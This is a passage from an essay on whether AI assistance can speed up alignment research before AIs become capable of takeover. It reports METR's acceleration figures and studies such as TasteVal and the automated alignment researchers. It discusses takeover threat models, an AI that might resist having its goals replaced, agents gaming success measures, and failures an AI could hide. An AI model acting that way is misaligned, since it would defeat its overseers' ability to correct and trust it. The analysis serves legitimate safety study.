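| 10 points | Original pace | 2 years | 2 years' worth |
| 20 points | Original pace | 1 year | 1 year's worth |
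| 20 points | Twice as fast | 1 year | 2 years' worth |
| 20 points | Four times as fast | 1 year | 4 years' worth |

If AIs double the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, developers reach D having done exactly as much alignment work as before. Christiano's point holds in that case, because faster capabilities progress hasn't reduced the amount of alignment work done by then, but AI assistance hasn't increased it either. To gain from that assistance, people need it to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or they need to direct more of it to alignment.

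Some work doesn't speed up. A legislature that takes 18 months to pass a law and set up an agency can do it in a two-year window but not in a one-year window, however good the AIs are at research. Experiments that need months of observation don't speed up either, nor do people who want to read the AIs' results before relying on them.

### Whether a good enough researcher could be harmless

MIRI's side has a more specific reason to think the window doesn't exist for alignment research. Optimists sometimes imagine AIs that are better than the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and working out what is true. Many fast copies of such an AI might well be able to take over the world. If so, the AI that optimists want to use for alignment research is already above D.

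The sceptics add that an AI like this would probably notice that its own goals were wrong. People's instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, and an AI can't ask a person about every one, so it has to get good at working out how competing aims fit together. It would then spend the equivalent of years studying what motivates AIs and what happens when those motives are slightly off. It would be strange for an AI this capable never to apply any of this to itself. Once it understood its situation, it would have to decide whether to help people replace its goals with better ones.

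Defenders of AI-assisted research object that this takes bad goals for granted. The sceptics answer that if people already knew how to build a powerful AI with good goals, they wouldn't need one to solve alignment for them. But this conflates aligning an AI that is only just good enough to take over the research with aligning one far beyond any human, and the first may be much easier. The weaker AI wouldn't have to share all human values. It would have to try honestly to do what its developers intended, including on open-ended work they couldn't easily check, and keep doing so as it learned more about itself.

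The defenders also concede that if people handed over all safety research to AIs and stopped checking it, misaligned AIs could take over, more or less by definition. Full automation is therefore above D even by their account. Below D, that leaves partial help, in which AIs run experiments, criticise ideas and write code while people keep enough control to survive a failure. Whether partial help is enough depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment consists of thousands of moderately difficult problems, more workers of ordinary ability will solve them sooner. If it needs a few ideas that only a genius would have, a million competent assistants might spend the whole window on peripheral work.

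I think neither side can settle this in the abstract.

 The research that AIs did in 2026 gives some idea of how much partial help is worth.

### How much AI speeds up work on AI

The best evidence on capabilities comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after about eleven weeks of studying the company's internal data and roughly 15 interviews with staff. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index the company compiles from many benchmarks. They improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

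METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, the use of AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the doubling that Christiano wrote about in 2022. AIs provided this speedup without taking over the world, so he was right that they could be very useful to AI researchers first.

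The index behind this figure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees' own estimates were much higher. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that those using the strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls, and because a company doesn't necessarily move faster when each employee does.

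If the invented scale rose in step with Anthropic's index, a window that lasted two years at the old pace would now last about one year. Across METR's confidence interval, it would last about nine to sixteen months. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

AIs were still mostly assisting people. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

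### Research judgement

An independent researcher needs judgement about which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from programming. The AI under test described each experiment to a second AI, the same one every time, which ran all the code and reported the results. The eight research problems were new and covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

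Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits without AI advice. The best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model and the best of the 20 tested, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as this baseline (95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

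AIs got much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no acceleration. This could matter a great deal for alignment, because speed is enough if the field mainly needs more of the work it already does, but not if it needs better ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked directly for new ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either, so the result may reflect the limits of working for 40 hours on one chip more than a limit on AIs. But the test gives no evidence that AIs can supply the breakthroughs that sceptics think alignment requires.

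Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though the experts had been able to see their scores. The drop was not statistically significant with only four problems. It is still a reason for concern about alignment research, because nobody has a scoring program that measures whether a superintelligence would leave people alive.

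In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found less sign of good judgement. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them before seeing any results. Another AI then tried to run all of them, and three AI auditors assessed the outcomes. The auditors judged 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that the models' choices were better than the experiment each model had written down first.

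The two results are compatible, because in *TasteVal* an AI could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, whereas in *rTaste* it had to choose in advance. AIs may be good at improving something step by step but only mediocre at predicting which direction is promising. That would suit them to work where each step produces a score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) fits this pattern, since it found that people still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas.

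### Measured help with alignment

METR's assessment was about capabilities, so its figure doesn't automatically apply to alignment research, where the evidence comes from experiments on particular problems.

In April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model work on how a weak AI can train a stronger one. The weak AI stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AIs smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the stronger AI does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

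The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they put in 800 hours between them, and two people could not have worked more than 336 hours in a week even without sleeping. Still, being able to put in so many hours at $22 an hour is much of what makes the agents useful. The more serious problem is that the results vanished in production, according to the rest of the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents' method worked on two small models but did not carry over to the kind of system that people use. This failure was harmless because somebody could try the method on the larger system and see that it didn't work.

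A second study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had a better outcome. Agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one known fault at a time, such as deception or a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, which is some evidence that a fix found on a weak system can still work on a modestly stronger one.

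The human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did, so the study does not show that the agents would beat a human team with the same chance to experiment. The study also concerned faults that people already understood well enough to write tests for, whereas Yudkowsky worries most about failures that first appear in an AI strong enough to hide them. Anthropic's own *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging.

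*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. Work on some alignment questions is so hard to supervise that both people and AIs will make mistakes nobody notices. Human researchers make somewhat different mistakes from one another, but copies of one model share the same training, so agreement among a hundred of them may be only slightly stronger evidence than one copy's opinion. AIs are also not yet good at catching such problems in each other's work. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested whether research agents could find where the measure of success had been gamed in a piece of work, and they did not do it well enough.

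These results support Christiano's claim about usefulness more than his claim about checking. AIs can already do alignment research that people find valuable, and they are below D as far as anyone can tell. But they succeed mostly where a test gives a clear answer, which is also where they help capabilities research most. It's much harder for a developer to see that a model would still be safe if it were able to take over than to see that it scores higher on a benchmark. So by default, the same AIs may well speed up capabilities more than alignment, which would leave developers with less alignment work done when they reach D.

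### The models outsiders can't see

Most of Anthropic's acceleration came from AIs it had not released. METR learned of three that had finished training between July and October 2026, so a one-year window could include several generations of models. These internal models made it untenable to argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

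It is hard for outsiders to know how much of the window is left. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. People with inside knowledge have been warning for some time that the situation is grim, and thezvi thinks outsiders should have taken those warnings more seriously before METR confirmed part of them.

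Their alarm doesn't show that any model has reached D. A model at 50 could frighten the people who work with it because of how quickly it got there. But their alarm does count against the more comfortable version of the sweet spot, in which developers know where they are and can decide calmly when to stop. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence that would help people judge how long the window will last could also shorten it.
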